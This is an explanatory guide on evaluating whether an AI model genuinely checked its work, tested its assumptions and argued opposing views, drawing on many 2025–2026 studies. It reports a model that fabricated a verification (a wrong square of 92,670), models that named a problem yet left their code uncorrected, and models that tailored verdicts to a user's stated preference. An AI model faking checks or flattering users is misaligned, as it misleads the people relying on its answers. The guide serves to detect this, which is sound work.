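If the model finds 6 of 20 errors in the original conversations and 14 of 20 in the fresh sessions, the setting clearly matters, but authorship may not be the reason. The original conversation may contain the misreading that led to the error, and the model may follow it again. To separate the two explanations, the reviewer can paste the entire conversation into a fresh session and present it as someone else's. The earlier text is the more likely cause if the model still misses the errors, and authorship is more likely if it finds them. Even a fresh session does not guarantee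 a good check, as the many misses in Song's experiment showed.

### When self-verification helps

There is also good evidence that self-verification can improve answers. Li and colleagues added the words "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished reasoning text and let the model continue, using 40 problems from each of their problem sets. On one set of logic problems, the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 27.5% to 77.5%. Averaged over the problem sets, the gain was 20 percentage points for this model, 9.6 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 3.2 and 0.7 for two others.

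The same words could also lower accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles that Llama 3.1 8B mostly solved, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 65% as it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Some of the large gains also need careful interpretation. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the same model went from 0% to 40%. Random guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the initial 0% suggests that the original responses often failed to state a usable answer. The added words may have helped the model finish its answer as much as verify it.

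Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Machnik used, achieved a more impressive result in Huang and Yang (2025), *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. They gave it the newly released problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and it solved five of the six using a self-verification procedure and carefully designed prompts. The score reflects the whole procedure, so we can't tell from it how much the verification contributed. But the result does show that a poor check in one chat is no reason to dismiss what the model can do when someone organises the checking.

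Training on text that contains many rechecks also makes models more accurate, apparently mostly by improving their first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning text cut off after the first, second or a later answer, up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the longest versions were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

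The researchers found the same pattern in two models that had undergone *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to right answers. First answers improved by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. Kang and colleagues also tried to teach correction directly by training models on more examples in which a recheck fixed a wrong answer. Even when every example was of this kind, the models fixed their own wrong answers no more often. Their explanation for the general gain is that text with many rechecks exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. If they are right, a model that often writes "let me verify" may deserve more trust than one trained without such text, but each instance of the phrase adds little further reason to trust the answer.

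None of these experiments includes a frontier model released in 2026. Kang, Long and Li and their colleagues all used open models, most of them small, although *First Try Matters* includes DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 685 billion parameters. The commercial models in the other two studies date from 2025. Newer models may well correct themselves more often. They also get more answers right at the first attempt, which raises the share of confirmatory reflections even if their checking improves. The percentages above are therefore not a reliable guide to current products. To find out how well a current product checks its work, a reader would need to plant errors and count how many it catches.

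### What to look for in the text

A reader who has only one response can still look for signs that a check could have caught a mistake. The most valuable sign is a second calculation that uses a different method and starts again from the facts in the question. In the loan example, a model could work out what the borrower would still owe after the full 20 years, or 240 payments. Payments of 1,212 euros bring the debt to about zero, while payments of 1,056 euros leave about 57,200 euros unpaid, which shows that the lower figure is wrong.

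A reader can next look for an intermediate value to recompute. In Machnik's case, the false verification gave a specific product, so anyone with a calculator can multiply 92,670 by itself and see that the product is wrong. If the model had written only "I double-checked the root", the reader would have had nothing to test. A reader doesn't need to redo everything and can start with the value the conclusion depends on most.

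A good check also specifies what would count as a failure. In the square root example, this could be "if the square of 92,670 is larger than the number in the question, the root is below 92,670". The table applies these signs to four checks that might follow the wrong loan payment of 1,056 euros.

| Text after the wrong answer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| "I double-checked the monthly payment." | Nothing, because it gives no value to recompute. |
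| "Putting the figures into the formula again gives 1,056." | A multiplication error, but not the wrong term if the model used 25 years again. |
| "The total cost is 1,056 × 300 = 316,800 euros." | The wrong term, if the reader notices that 20 years has 240 months and not 300. |
| "After 240 payments the debt should be zero, but 57,200 euros remain." | The wrong payment, provided that the model then corrects its answer. |

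The multiplication in the table's third check is correct. It did not help the model and confirms nothing about the payment, but it shows the reader how many months the model used. This is a reason to prefer responses that show their working, even when that working does not faithfully report how the model reached its answer.

All of these signs can appear in a fabricated check, as the false square did, so the reader should recompute at least one value before treating them as evidence of a real check. If the response contains no value to recompute, the reader can ask the model to work out the answer by a second method and show the figures. The reply may well settle whether the answer is right, but it is a new check and doesn't show whether the original "I double-checked" was true.

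## Was a flagged assumption tested?

Suppose a company asks a model whether to launch a subscription service in a region with 2 million households, and it needs 150,000 customers to cover its costs. The response recommends the launch and adds, "This assumes that 10% of households sign up," which would bring in 200,000 customers. The sentence is useful because a manager who knows the region may see at once that 10% is too high. But the model could have flagged 10% or 30% in the same way, whether or not anything supported the figure.

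A response that tests an assumption not only names it but also gives evidence for it, finds the value at which the conclusion changes, and revises the conclusion or its confidence based on the result.

| Step | What the response could contain |
|---|---|
| Naming the assumption | "This assumes that 10% of households sign up." |
| Giving evidence | "In a trial in this region, 92 of 1,000 households signed up." |
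| Finding the break-even value | "The launch fails if fewer than 7.5% of households sign up." |
| Revising the conclusion | "Expect about 184,000 customers rather than 200,000. The margin is thin, so run a larger trial first." |

A response can name its assumptions without testing them and still look careful, especially if it lists eight or ten under their own heading. Flagging an assumption doesn't count as a check, because it couldn't have shown the assumption to be wrong. The flag still tells the reader where to look, so a reviewer should keep it and treat the assumption as untested.

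### The break-even value

The break-even rate is the number of customers needed divided by the number of households, or 150,000/2,000,000 = 7.5%. The reader therefore only needs to know whether the evidence supports adoption above 7.5%, not whether adoption will be 10%.

If good evidence put adoption at 8.5%, the assumption would be wrong, but the launch would still bring in 170,000 customers, enough to break even. Evidence can also be consistent with the assumption without showing that the launch would break even. Suppose 46 of 500 households in a trial signed up, which is 9.2%. Wilson's formula, used earlier for planted errors, gives a 95% interval of 7.0% to 12.1%. The interval includes 10%, but it also includes rates at which the company loses money. The same 9.2% in a trial of 1,000 households gives an interval of 7.6% to 11.2%, whose lower end is just above the break-even rate. Both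 intervals allow only for chance. If the trial offered a discount, or if the figure comes from a survey of what people say they would buy, the response also has to explain why the figure applies to the real launch.

Break-even values help a reviewer decide what to check first. At 10% adoption, the launch fails if the region has fewer than 1.5 million households. Either the adoption rate or the household count would have to be more than a third too high to make the launch fail on its own. A household count from a recent census is very unlikely to be that wrong, but a guess about adoption could easily be.

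Varying one assumption at a time can miss a failure. The company still gets 170,000 customers if it can reach only 1.7 million households and 10% sign up, or if it can reach all 2 million and only 8.5% sign up. But if it can reach only 1.7 million and only 8.5% sign up, it gets 144,500 customers and loses money. A reviewer should try unfavourable but plausible values together.

Some assumptions are either true or false, so they have no break-even value. For example, if advice on a loan assumes that the bank permits early repayment, the reviewer can check whether the advice would still make sense if it didn't.

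The reviewer can also test whether the model's recommendation depends on the assumption it flagged. In a fresh session, they repeat the request but state that 6% of households will sign up, which gives 120,000 customers. This resembles planting an error, except that the changed figure is openly part of the task. If the model still recommends the launch and gives no new reason, the flagged assumption had little effect on the recommendation.

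### How often models stop at naming

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, had language models write full reports on 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling. One problem was to track moving targets from radar measurements. The researchers scored each stage of the work separately, including developing assumptions, and looked for the causes of scores below 8 out of 10. They reported these causes for Qwen3-235B, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's o4-mini.

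The most common cause of low scores at the assumptions stage was "assumptions not checked", meaning that a report stated a testable assumption but offered no test of it. This cause ranks first in both the paper's text and its results table, but its share of low-scoring cases is about 78% to 83% in the text and 67% to 74% in the table, depending on the model.

According to the same table, 38% to 45% of the low-scoring cases did not discuss how an assumption affected the results, so they contained nothing like a break-even value. About 1% or fewer had an unrealistic assumption. The models had mostly chosen plausible assumptions but had not tested them. Liu and colleagues also found that later stages rarely corrected weaknesses from earlier ones. The reports could still look careful enough to score highly on a general rubric.

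These percentages describe only the low-scoring parts of the reports. A language model grouped the evaluation comments by cause, so the shares depend partly on how it separated one cause from another. All four models date from 2025.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 newer OpenAI and Anthropic models to write code that predicts an outcome from past records. In one setting, the code had to predict whether a child reported to a welfare hotline would be reported again, so that staff could decide which new cases to investigate. Some children in the synthetic records had received an investigation and family services, which may have lowered their later risk. Code trained on all the records would therefore rate similar children as safer than they would be without help.

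One remedy is to train only on the cases that staff did not investigate. This works only under certain assumptions. The most important is that investigated and uninvestigated children with the same recorded features would have had similar outcomes without services. That assumption would be false if staff had acted on something the records leave out, such as how frightened a caller sounded.

When the models were told to use this remedy, almost all did, but few named any assumption behind it. Across three settings, the six models tested in August 2026 named at least one in 2.4% of their responses with suitable code (13 of 534). The five newer models tested in September did so in 21.1% (95 of 450). Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, and GPT-6 Astra in 1 of 30.

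The low rates apply to that wording of the request. When the request described how staff would use the predictions and let the model choose the method, the newer models named an assumption in 413 of the 427 child-welfare responses this measure covered. A model that has to choose a method may be more likely to explain what the method relies on. When the request stated both the assumption and the remedy, all 150 child-welfare responses from the newer models named an assumption, but they could have done so by repeating the user's words.

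Even the score of 29 out of 30 measures only whether assumptions were named. The scoring rules accepted a single assumption and did not require the response to consider whether it was likely to hold.

The experiment also shows that a model can recognise a problem without revising its work. When the request gave no guidance, 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare responses (57%) explained that the services distort the records but did not correct for this in their code. In 63 of the 86, the response also warned that the code did not estimate risk without services. The warning helps anyone who reads it, but the agency still has code that predicts the wrong thing. When the request plainly described the decision, the newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses across the three settings. An AI judge scored the responses. In a validation sample of 105 responses from newer models,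 it agreed with a human author 95 times on whether a response acknowledged the problem and 104 times on whether the code was suitable.

Asking a model how sure it is does not replace a test. Zhang and Coston asked the six older models to rate their confidence that their choice of training records avoided the distortion, once as a percentage and once in words. Both questions also let the model answer that its approach made no attempt to avoid the distortion. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model gave that answer to the percentage question but chose a level of confidence when asked in words. The code was identical both times, but the questions also differed slightly in wording, so the scale may not be the only cause.

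### Key assumptions checks in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts must often judge what a foreign government will do from incomplete and sometimes deceptive information, so they have to make assumptions. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) collects techniques for challenging them. One is the *key assumptions check*, in which analysts systematically list and question the assumptions behind a judgement. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* summarises a version from a textbook by Beebe and Pherson. A group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions, criticises each one, sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and then refines the list. Outsiders matter because a team may not notice an assumption all its members share.

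*Linchpin analysis*, a related method, focuses on the assumptions that matter most to a conclusion. Doug MacEachin, a senior manager at the CIA, advocated it. He called the assumptions underlying an argument "linchpins" and wanted analysts to spell them out, according to Sheen (2023) in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Fleisher and Bensoussan (2007), in *Linchpin Analysis*, describe them as the assumptions that could make or break an analyst's view. In the launch example, the adoption rate is a linchpin because a plausible error in it would reverse the recommendation.

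Naming an assumption is not enough, as the 2002 hunt for the Washington snipers shows. ASIS's *In Search of: Unbiased Investigation* (2007) recounts that investigators told the public the attacker was probably driving a white van or box truck. Police and drivers watched for white vans and disregarded the snipers' dark blue Chevrolet Caprice, and this delayed the snipers' capture. Everyone in the region already knew about the assumption, so flagging it again would not have helped.

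Training slides by Pherson Associates (2010) apply a key assumptions check to the case. They list five descriptions that cannot all be of the same vehicle, including a panel van with no writing, a panel van with lettering on the side, and a small box truck. White vans are common, so witnesses may have noticed whichever one was nearby. The slides' evidence table also includes a suspicious Caprice. On this evidence, a group should have listed the white van as "uncertain" and kept looking for other vehicles. However, the slides date from long after the arrests, and a faulty assumption is easier to find when the answer is known.

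There is little evidence on how much such techniques improve analysis. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by the research organisation RAND, reviewed a limited sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the others, but some did not make their key assumptions clear. Careful analysts may also be more likely to use the techniques, and the report suggested controlled experiments to measure what the techniques contribute. An AI response therefore deserves no credit just for having a section headed "Key assumptions check". The reviewer has to look for an assumption that the response classed as uncertain or unsupported, and for what the response did as a result.

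### Robustness checks in economics

Economists often run *robustness checks*, repeating an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result holds. A doctoral student who had never heard a speaker report a failed check asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether that was suspicious. Gelman (2017) replied that the official reason for these checks is to learn how conclusions change when assumptions change, but he thinks the usual reason is to show that the main analysis is fine. Researchers who want to satisfy a sceptical referee have a strong motive to find that the result holds, and so they find that it does. Gelman adds that he has done this himself.

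In the launch example, a response could report that its recommendation is "robust to adoption rates between 9% and 11%". The arithmetic is right, since those rates give 180,000 and 220,000 customers, but every rate in that range is above the 7.5% the plan needs, so the check could not have failed. Testing 6% to 12%, or 120,000 to 240,000 customers, would show where the plan fails. For missing data, a commenter on Gelman's post similarly recommends trying some assumptions extreme enough to overturn the original conclusion.

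Choosing a narrow range is only one way to make a check pass. Spescha, in *Robustness Checks*, points out that researchers often choose their main analysis because it is robust, so its robustness is no surprise. He recommends that independent researchers start again from the beginning. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn argues that robustness checks also miss errors in the choice of hypothesis. In his example, a researcher with data from a spelling competition tests six ideas, such as discrimination, peer effects and the weather, and writes a paper about the one that worked. If all six are false, there is still a 26% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold. If the scores happened to be related to the weather in these data, they probably still will be when the researcher analyses the same data slightly differently.

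The economist Marc Bellemare defends the long tables of robustness checks in economics papers because non-experimental data can be analysed in many ways, and the tables are meant to show that the authors did not report only the analysis that gave the result they wanted. A commenter on Gelman's post makes a similar case, comparing the checks to a list of frequently asked questions. Readers wonder whether a particular choice mattered, and the authors tell them that they tried the alternative. Gelman answered that he objects to a method whose goal is to show that the main analysis is right, but not to checks made in a spirit of open exploration.

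Both sides can be right, because a check that answers a reader's real doubt is informative even if its author hoped it would pass. A reader of a finished paper cannot choose its checks, but someone using an AI model can pick the unfavourable values themselves, before seeing any results, and ask the model to recalculate.

The number of checks the model tried also matters, as in the earlier example of ten checks and one reported pass. Fishman and Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, argue that a fixed set of robustness checks is weaker evidence when tests become easy to run, and that journals should demand more from authors who can search through more analyses. The reviewer should ask for the results of every version the model ran, or at minimum the least favourable one.

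A failed robustness check does not refute a conclusion. *Learning from Penguins* (2023), a post on an econometrics blog, treats a failure as the start of a discussion about which assumptions are right. The launch loses money at 6% adoption, but that is no reason to cancel it if a good trial has ruled out 6%. Without evidence, though, a response can't dismiss the failure at 6% by saying "we believe 10% is more realistic."

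### Assumptions that nobody named

The assumption that matters most may be missing from the response. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models fill gaps with unstated assumptions. They gave five models a passage from a confidentiality agreement and a statement, and asked whether the passage implied the statement, contradicted it, or did neither. One passage limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", while the statement limited it to the purposes stated in the agreement. The statement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the passage does not establish.

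With a simple request, the models answered that the passage implied the statement in 12% to 30% of all pairs when it neither implied nor contradicted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 20%. It fell to about 4% when Claude translated each pair into logical formulas, with its assumptions written out, and a separate program worked out what followed from the formulas alone. But the translation often went wrong, and overall accuracy fell for the other four models. Some of the apparent mistakes are also debatable, because the human annotators disagreed on 19% of the pairs, mostly over whether the passage was sufficient.

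A reader can look for these gaps by supposing that every stated fact is true and imagining how the conclusion could still be false. In the launch example, the region could have 2 million households, 10% of them could sign up, and the company could still lose money if customers cancel. If more than a quarter of the 200,000 leave before the company recovers its costs, fewer than 150,000 remain. The recommendation therefore also assumed a cancellation rate below 25%, and nothing in the response would have led the manager to check it.

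Even expert readers may accept an AI's assumptions. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which expert analysts worked with AI agents. The researchers randomly assigned each agent an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts selected the measure their agent favoured. The choice of measure is itself an assumption, but a response may present it as part of the task.

### Questions for the reviewer

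| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the response name the assumptions that could overturn its conclusion? | It lists safe ones, such as stable exchange rates, and omits cancellations. |
| What is the evidence for each important assumption? | "10% is a typical industry figure," without a source or a comparable case. |
| At what value does the conclusion change? | The response varies adoption only from 9% to 11%. |
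| What happens if several assumptions are wrong together? | Each calculation changes one figure and leaves the others at their best values. |
| Did the test change anything? | The trial shows 9.2%, but the forecast is still 200,000 customers. |
| Does the caveat survive in the conclusion? | The body has "if 10% sign up", but the summary has "the launch will bring in 200,000 customers". |

It is easy to miss that a caveat is absent from the conclusion when it appears elsewhere in the response. To check, the reviewer can read the summary alone and ask whether a manager would learn from it which fact could reverse the recommendation. A summary that says only "Results may vary" fails this test, as does one with no caveat. "Launch only if you expect at least 7.5% of households to sign up and stay" passes and takes only one sentence.

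## Were opposing positions argued or only mentioned?

The loan response at the start contained the sentence "One could object that the fees cancel the savings, but over 20 years they do not." It names an objection and rejects it without giving the fees or the savings. Considering an objection is a real check only if doing so could have changed the recommendation, and a model could add a sentence like this to any recommendation.

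Suppose a town council asks a model whether to close its main shopping street to cars. The model recommends closure, which many shopkeepers oppose. The response could deal with them in a token paragraph:

> Some shopkeepers may worry about losing customers. However, pedestrian streets are generally good for business, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The council should close the street permanently.

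Or it could argue their case:

> Shopkeepers point out that many customers drive in to collect heavy goods and will go to the retail park if they can't stop nearby. When a neighbouring town closed its main street, sales there fell by 12% in a year. Sales on similar streets that stayed open fell by 7%, so the closure may account for about 5 percentage points of the fall. Nothing in the plan rules out a loss of that size here. The council should close the street for a six-month trial, keep a loading bay, and check the sales figures before making the closure permanent.

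The two paragraphs differ on four criteria. A response can meet three and fail the fourth, so the table gives a token version and an argued version for each criterion.

| Criterion | Token | Argued |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents would accept the statement of their case. | "Shopkeepers dislike change and want free parking at their own doors." | "Many customers drive in to collect heavy goods." |
| It uses their strongest evidence. | "In a survey, 55% of shopkeepers expected lower sales." | "Sales in the neighbouring town fell by 12%." |
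| The reply meets that evidence. | "But the air will be cleaner." | "Similar streets that stayed open lost 7%." |
| The conclusion says what the objection cost it. | "The council should close the street permanently." | "Close it for a six-month trial and keep a loading bay." |

An objection does not always have to change the recommendation. If similar streets had also lost 12%, the neighbouring town's figures would give no reason to expect a loss, and the response could keep its original recommendation as long as it explained why. But it is a warning sign when a response concedes a serious point and then recommends exactly what it would have recommended anyway.

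### Where the criteria come from

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a case know little even about that side. He thought they had to hear opposing arguments in their most persuasive form from people who believe them, not just from their own teachers, who present the refutations as well. The same problem arises when an AI response states an objection and answers it in the same paragraph, because the reader sees only the version of the objection that the response answers.

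The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test* to check whether someone can state a view they reject. The person poses as a supporter of that view among real supporters, and other supporters question them all and try to identify the impostor. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's 2011 claim that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives could not explain what liberals think. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing this test among its aims for Claude, which it explains as describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

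A reader can run a small version of this test by showing the opposing paragraph, without the reply, to someone who holds the view and asking what they would change. A shopkeeper would probably correct "may worry about losing customers" within seconds. Passing shows only that the paragraph states the view acceptably. A paragraph can pass by using familiar phrases while leaving out the best evidence, so the other criteria still apply.

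The best support for examining the reply comes from an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), *Considering the Opposite*. Students with strong views on capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. People in this situation tend to find fault with the study that contradicts them and end up more convinced than before. The students still did this when told to be objective and unbiased, but not when told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

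The same question can be asked of a model's reply. The argued paragraph discounts the neighbouring town's losses because sales were falling elsewhere too. If the response also cites a town where sales rose by 8% after a closure, it should compare that rise with the general trend as well, because correcting only the figure that counts against its conclusion is unfair to the evidence.

### Does it matter that someone told the model to object?

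Mill wrote that where real opponents don't exist, we should imagine them and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate can devise. Many organisations do this by assigning someone to argue against a plan. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, tested whether an assigned opponent works as well as a sincere one. One member of a small group argued against the majority, either apparently from conviction or because the experimenters had openly assigned the role. The assigned role had three versions, which differed in what the group knew about the member's own opinion. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three.

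This result only partly applies to AI. The experiment measured how a dissenter affected other people's thinking, not whether an assigned dissenter's arguments were worse. A model's objection may therefore be well argued and still do little to make the reader reconsider, especially if it looks routine. A sincere opponent also keeps pressing after a weak answer, whereas a model that writes both the objection and the reply can end the exchange there. When real opponents exist, it is better to read what they wrote or ask them.

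Telling a model to object can also make its answer worse. Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, asked 21 models to answer school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions, write a contradictory answer to each, and then reconcile the two. Some models hardly opposed their first answers. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano's supposed contradiction gave a different answer only 15.5% of the time, compared with 97% for OpenAI's o1.

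All 21 models were less accurate after reconciling the two answers than at first, on both sets of questions. On the mathematics problems, o3 fell only from 97.1% to 93.6%, but GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4% to 56.2%. Abbasloo treats both weak opposition and lost accuracy as signs of poor reasoning, but the lost accuracy is more convincing. These problems have one right answer, which the models usually found at the first attempt, so an answer that contradicted the first was nearly always wrong, and failing to argue well for it is weak evidence of poor reasoning. But a model that gives up a right answer after reading a bad argument for a wrong one has not weighed the objection. A changed verdict therefore doesn't prove that the model considered the opposing case well.

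### Which arguments models find and miss

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI essays on the same contested questions. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote 23,381 essays. An AI judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments were substantially the same. In a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time on whether the arguments were the same.

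When the models received only the question, they mostly made the same argument. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, and others wrote about religious purification rituals or how standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

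Kim and colleagues also tested asking for variety, as someone who wants opposing arguments would. When they told a model to make its essays as different as possible, it produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. The five models together produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. A model is therefore likely to give the standard objection to closing a street, but it may miss one that only a local pharmacist would think of.

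The models' supporting points were also more general. Human writers tended to name a specific case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models wrote that "research indicates" something or recommended an abstract reform. Giving a model a writer's main argument, background and tone did not solve the problem. When the same model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41% of those people's own points. This matters for the criterion of strongest evidence, because an opponent might accept a general statement of their view but still find their best evidence missing.

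A unique argument is not necessarily a good one, and *Argument Collapse* did not measure quality or accuracy. Its models also wrote their own essays rather than answering an opponent. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring quality in *ArgBench*. They had four openly available models write counterarguments to 50 arguments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. Three people rated each counterargument from 1 to 5 on how well it was argued, how well it countered the original, and how relevant it was.

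The best model, Mistral-22b, scored 3.49 for arguing, 3.49 for countering and 2.67 for relevance after training on this specific task. Trained only on other argumentation tasks, it scored 2.68, 2.81 and 2.22. Without the specific training, all four models did slightly better at countering than at arguing. Ajjour and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models take an opposing stance more easily than they support it with reasons. The token paragraph about the shopkeepers also takes an opposing stance without supporting it well.

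These ratings are weak evidence about current commercial models, since the largest of the four models tested had 32 billion parameters. People did not rate human-written counterarguments, so we also don't know how far below a good human reply a score of 2.7 is. The study does show that relying on an automatic score is risky. A program that compared the counterarguments with human-written ones gave Mistral-22b 0.825 with the specific training and 0.791 without it, a small difference beside the 0.8-point drop in the human rating for arguing.

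### What developers' tests of even-handedness measure

Anthropic tests how AI models treat opposing political views by using pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour, for example one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. Its test from November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for *even-handedness*, which meant whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also graded each response for *opposing perspectives*, which meant whether the response acknowledged the other side, for instance with sentences containing "however" or "although".

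| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The scores for even-handedness and opposing perspectives measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides most alike and Llama 4 treated them least alike, yet Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini did. Neither score measures whether a response argued the opposing case well. Two equally shallow responses count as even-handed, and "however, critics disagree" counts as acknowledging another perspective. A low score for opposing perspectives can also be appropriate, since many of the requests were for a persuasive essay on one side.

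The comparison between companies is less certain than the percentages make it look, because the models ran with different settings and only some had instructions from their developer. The test also covers mainly US politics and evaluates one response at a time.

More recent Claude models acknowledge opposing views more often. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did so substantially more than Opus 4.7, and in July that the rate on claude.ai had risen further, from 59.5% of responses for Opus 4.8 to 75.8% for Opus 5. Opus 5 was also more consistent in how firmly it argued and how many caveats it added when asked to write for each side. But as models mention opposing views more routinely, a mention becomes weaker evidence that the model weighed the view in a particular case.

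An AI grader may also mistake a neutral-sounding response for one that engages with the request. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the request asked. This happened even though GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise.

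The point of the ideological Turing test is whether people on each side accept the account of their views, but Anthropic did not ask them. Their opinion can differ from a grader's. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics. These perceptions are direct evidence of whether each side finds the treatment fair, though they do not prove bias.

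### Asking for the opposing case separately

A reader can find out whether a model left out a stronger objection by asking for the opposing case alone:

1. Open a fresh session and give the model the same facts, but not the original answer.
2. Ask for the strongest case against the recommendation, in words its supporters would endorse and with the evidence they rely on.
3. List the arguments that appear in this case but not in the original response.
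4. For each one, check the evidence and ask whether it would change the recommendation if it were true.

Suppose the fresh session raises three points that the token paragraph left out: the neighbouring town's sales figures, the needs of disabled visitors who have to park near the shops, and a complaint that the new posts would be ugly. The look of the posts would hardly affect the decision, but the needs of disabled visitors would, because the council would have to provide reserved spaces. The model could evidently have produced a stronger opposing case than the one it answered, so the reader can give it the missing arguments and ask for a new recommendation.

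If the fresh session adds nothing, the original response may have been thorough, or the model may have missed the same arguments twice. Asking other models helps less than one might expect. If five models each independently found half of the human arguments, together they would find about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). In *Argument Collapse*, they found only 73.9%, so they must often have missed the same ones. For an important decision, the reader should also look for something a real opponent has written.

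The reader should not let a model choose the better of the two opposing cases, because all six automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tried tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unusual ones. The extra arguments also need checking, since a model asked for the strongest possible case may invent evidence for it. In *Argument Collapse*, 40% to 52% of the main arguments that models produced when asked for variety matched nothing the human writers had said. Some may be good, but the reader can't assume that anyone holds them.

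### Reversing the user's preference

A model may also tailor its verdict to what the user seems to want. In the *reversed-preference test*, the reviewer writes two versions of a request that differ only in one sentence. One includes "I'm inclined to close the street" and the other "I'm inclined to keep it open". A third version with no preference gives a baseline. The reviewer runs each version in several fresh sessions and counts how often each option is recommended.

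If the model recommends closure in 9 of 10 sessions when the user favours it and in 3 of 10 when the user opposes it, its verdict depends on the user's view. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The reviewer should also compare the opposing paragraphs, because the model can give the same verdict but cut the objections to a sentence whenever the user would dislike them.

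OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar but larger test. The test has five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the responses for five kinds of bias, including *asymmetric coverage*, which means emphasising one view where several are legitimate. The models showed little bias when the question was neutral or slightly slanted, and moderate bias when it was charged. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

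OpenAI's questions often differ in more than their slant. The neutral question about the US border covers security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. A good answer to the second would cover less. A reviewer avoids this problem by changing only the sentence that states the preference.

The evidence in the request also has to stay the same, because new arguments are a legitimate reason to change a verdict. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five openly available models yes-or-no questions on 30 controversial topics, with and without short arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B supported that side on 10% of topics without the arguments and 43% with them. Arguments borrowed from other topics had less effect, so Cisneros-Velarde concludes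 that the models were responding to the content, not just trying to please the user. But relevant arguments, unlike borrowed ones, also reveal which side the user is on, so the experiment can't fully separate these two explanations. A request that changes only the user's stated preference can separate them.

For the same reason, the reviewer should not change what the user values. A council that cares most about clean air may reasonably get different advice from one that cares most about shop income. Ignoring this difference would make the verdict worse without making it fairer.

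A reviewer can also adapt the instruction from the capital punishment experiment and run the test by keeping the preference fixed and reversing a piece of evidence, for example by saying that sales in the neighbouring town rose by 12% instead of falling. The model may well change its recommendation, but it should assess the method the same way. If it objects that "one town is too small a sample" only in the version where sales fell, its criticism depended on the result.

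### When a brief dismissal is enough

Requiring a response to argue the opposing case for every claim would lead to *false balance*, which makes a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. A response doesn't need to argue that 12 × 12 is something other than 144, and Abbasloo's results suggest that asking for such an argument can do harm.

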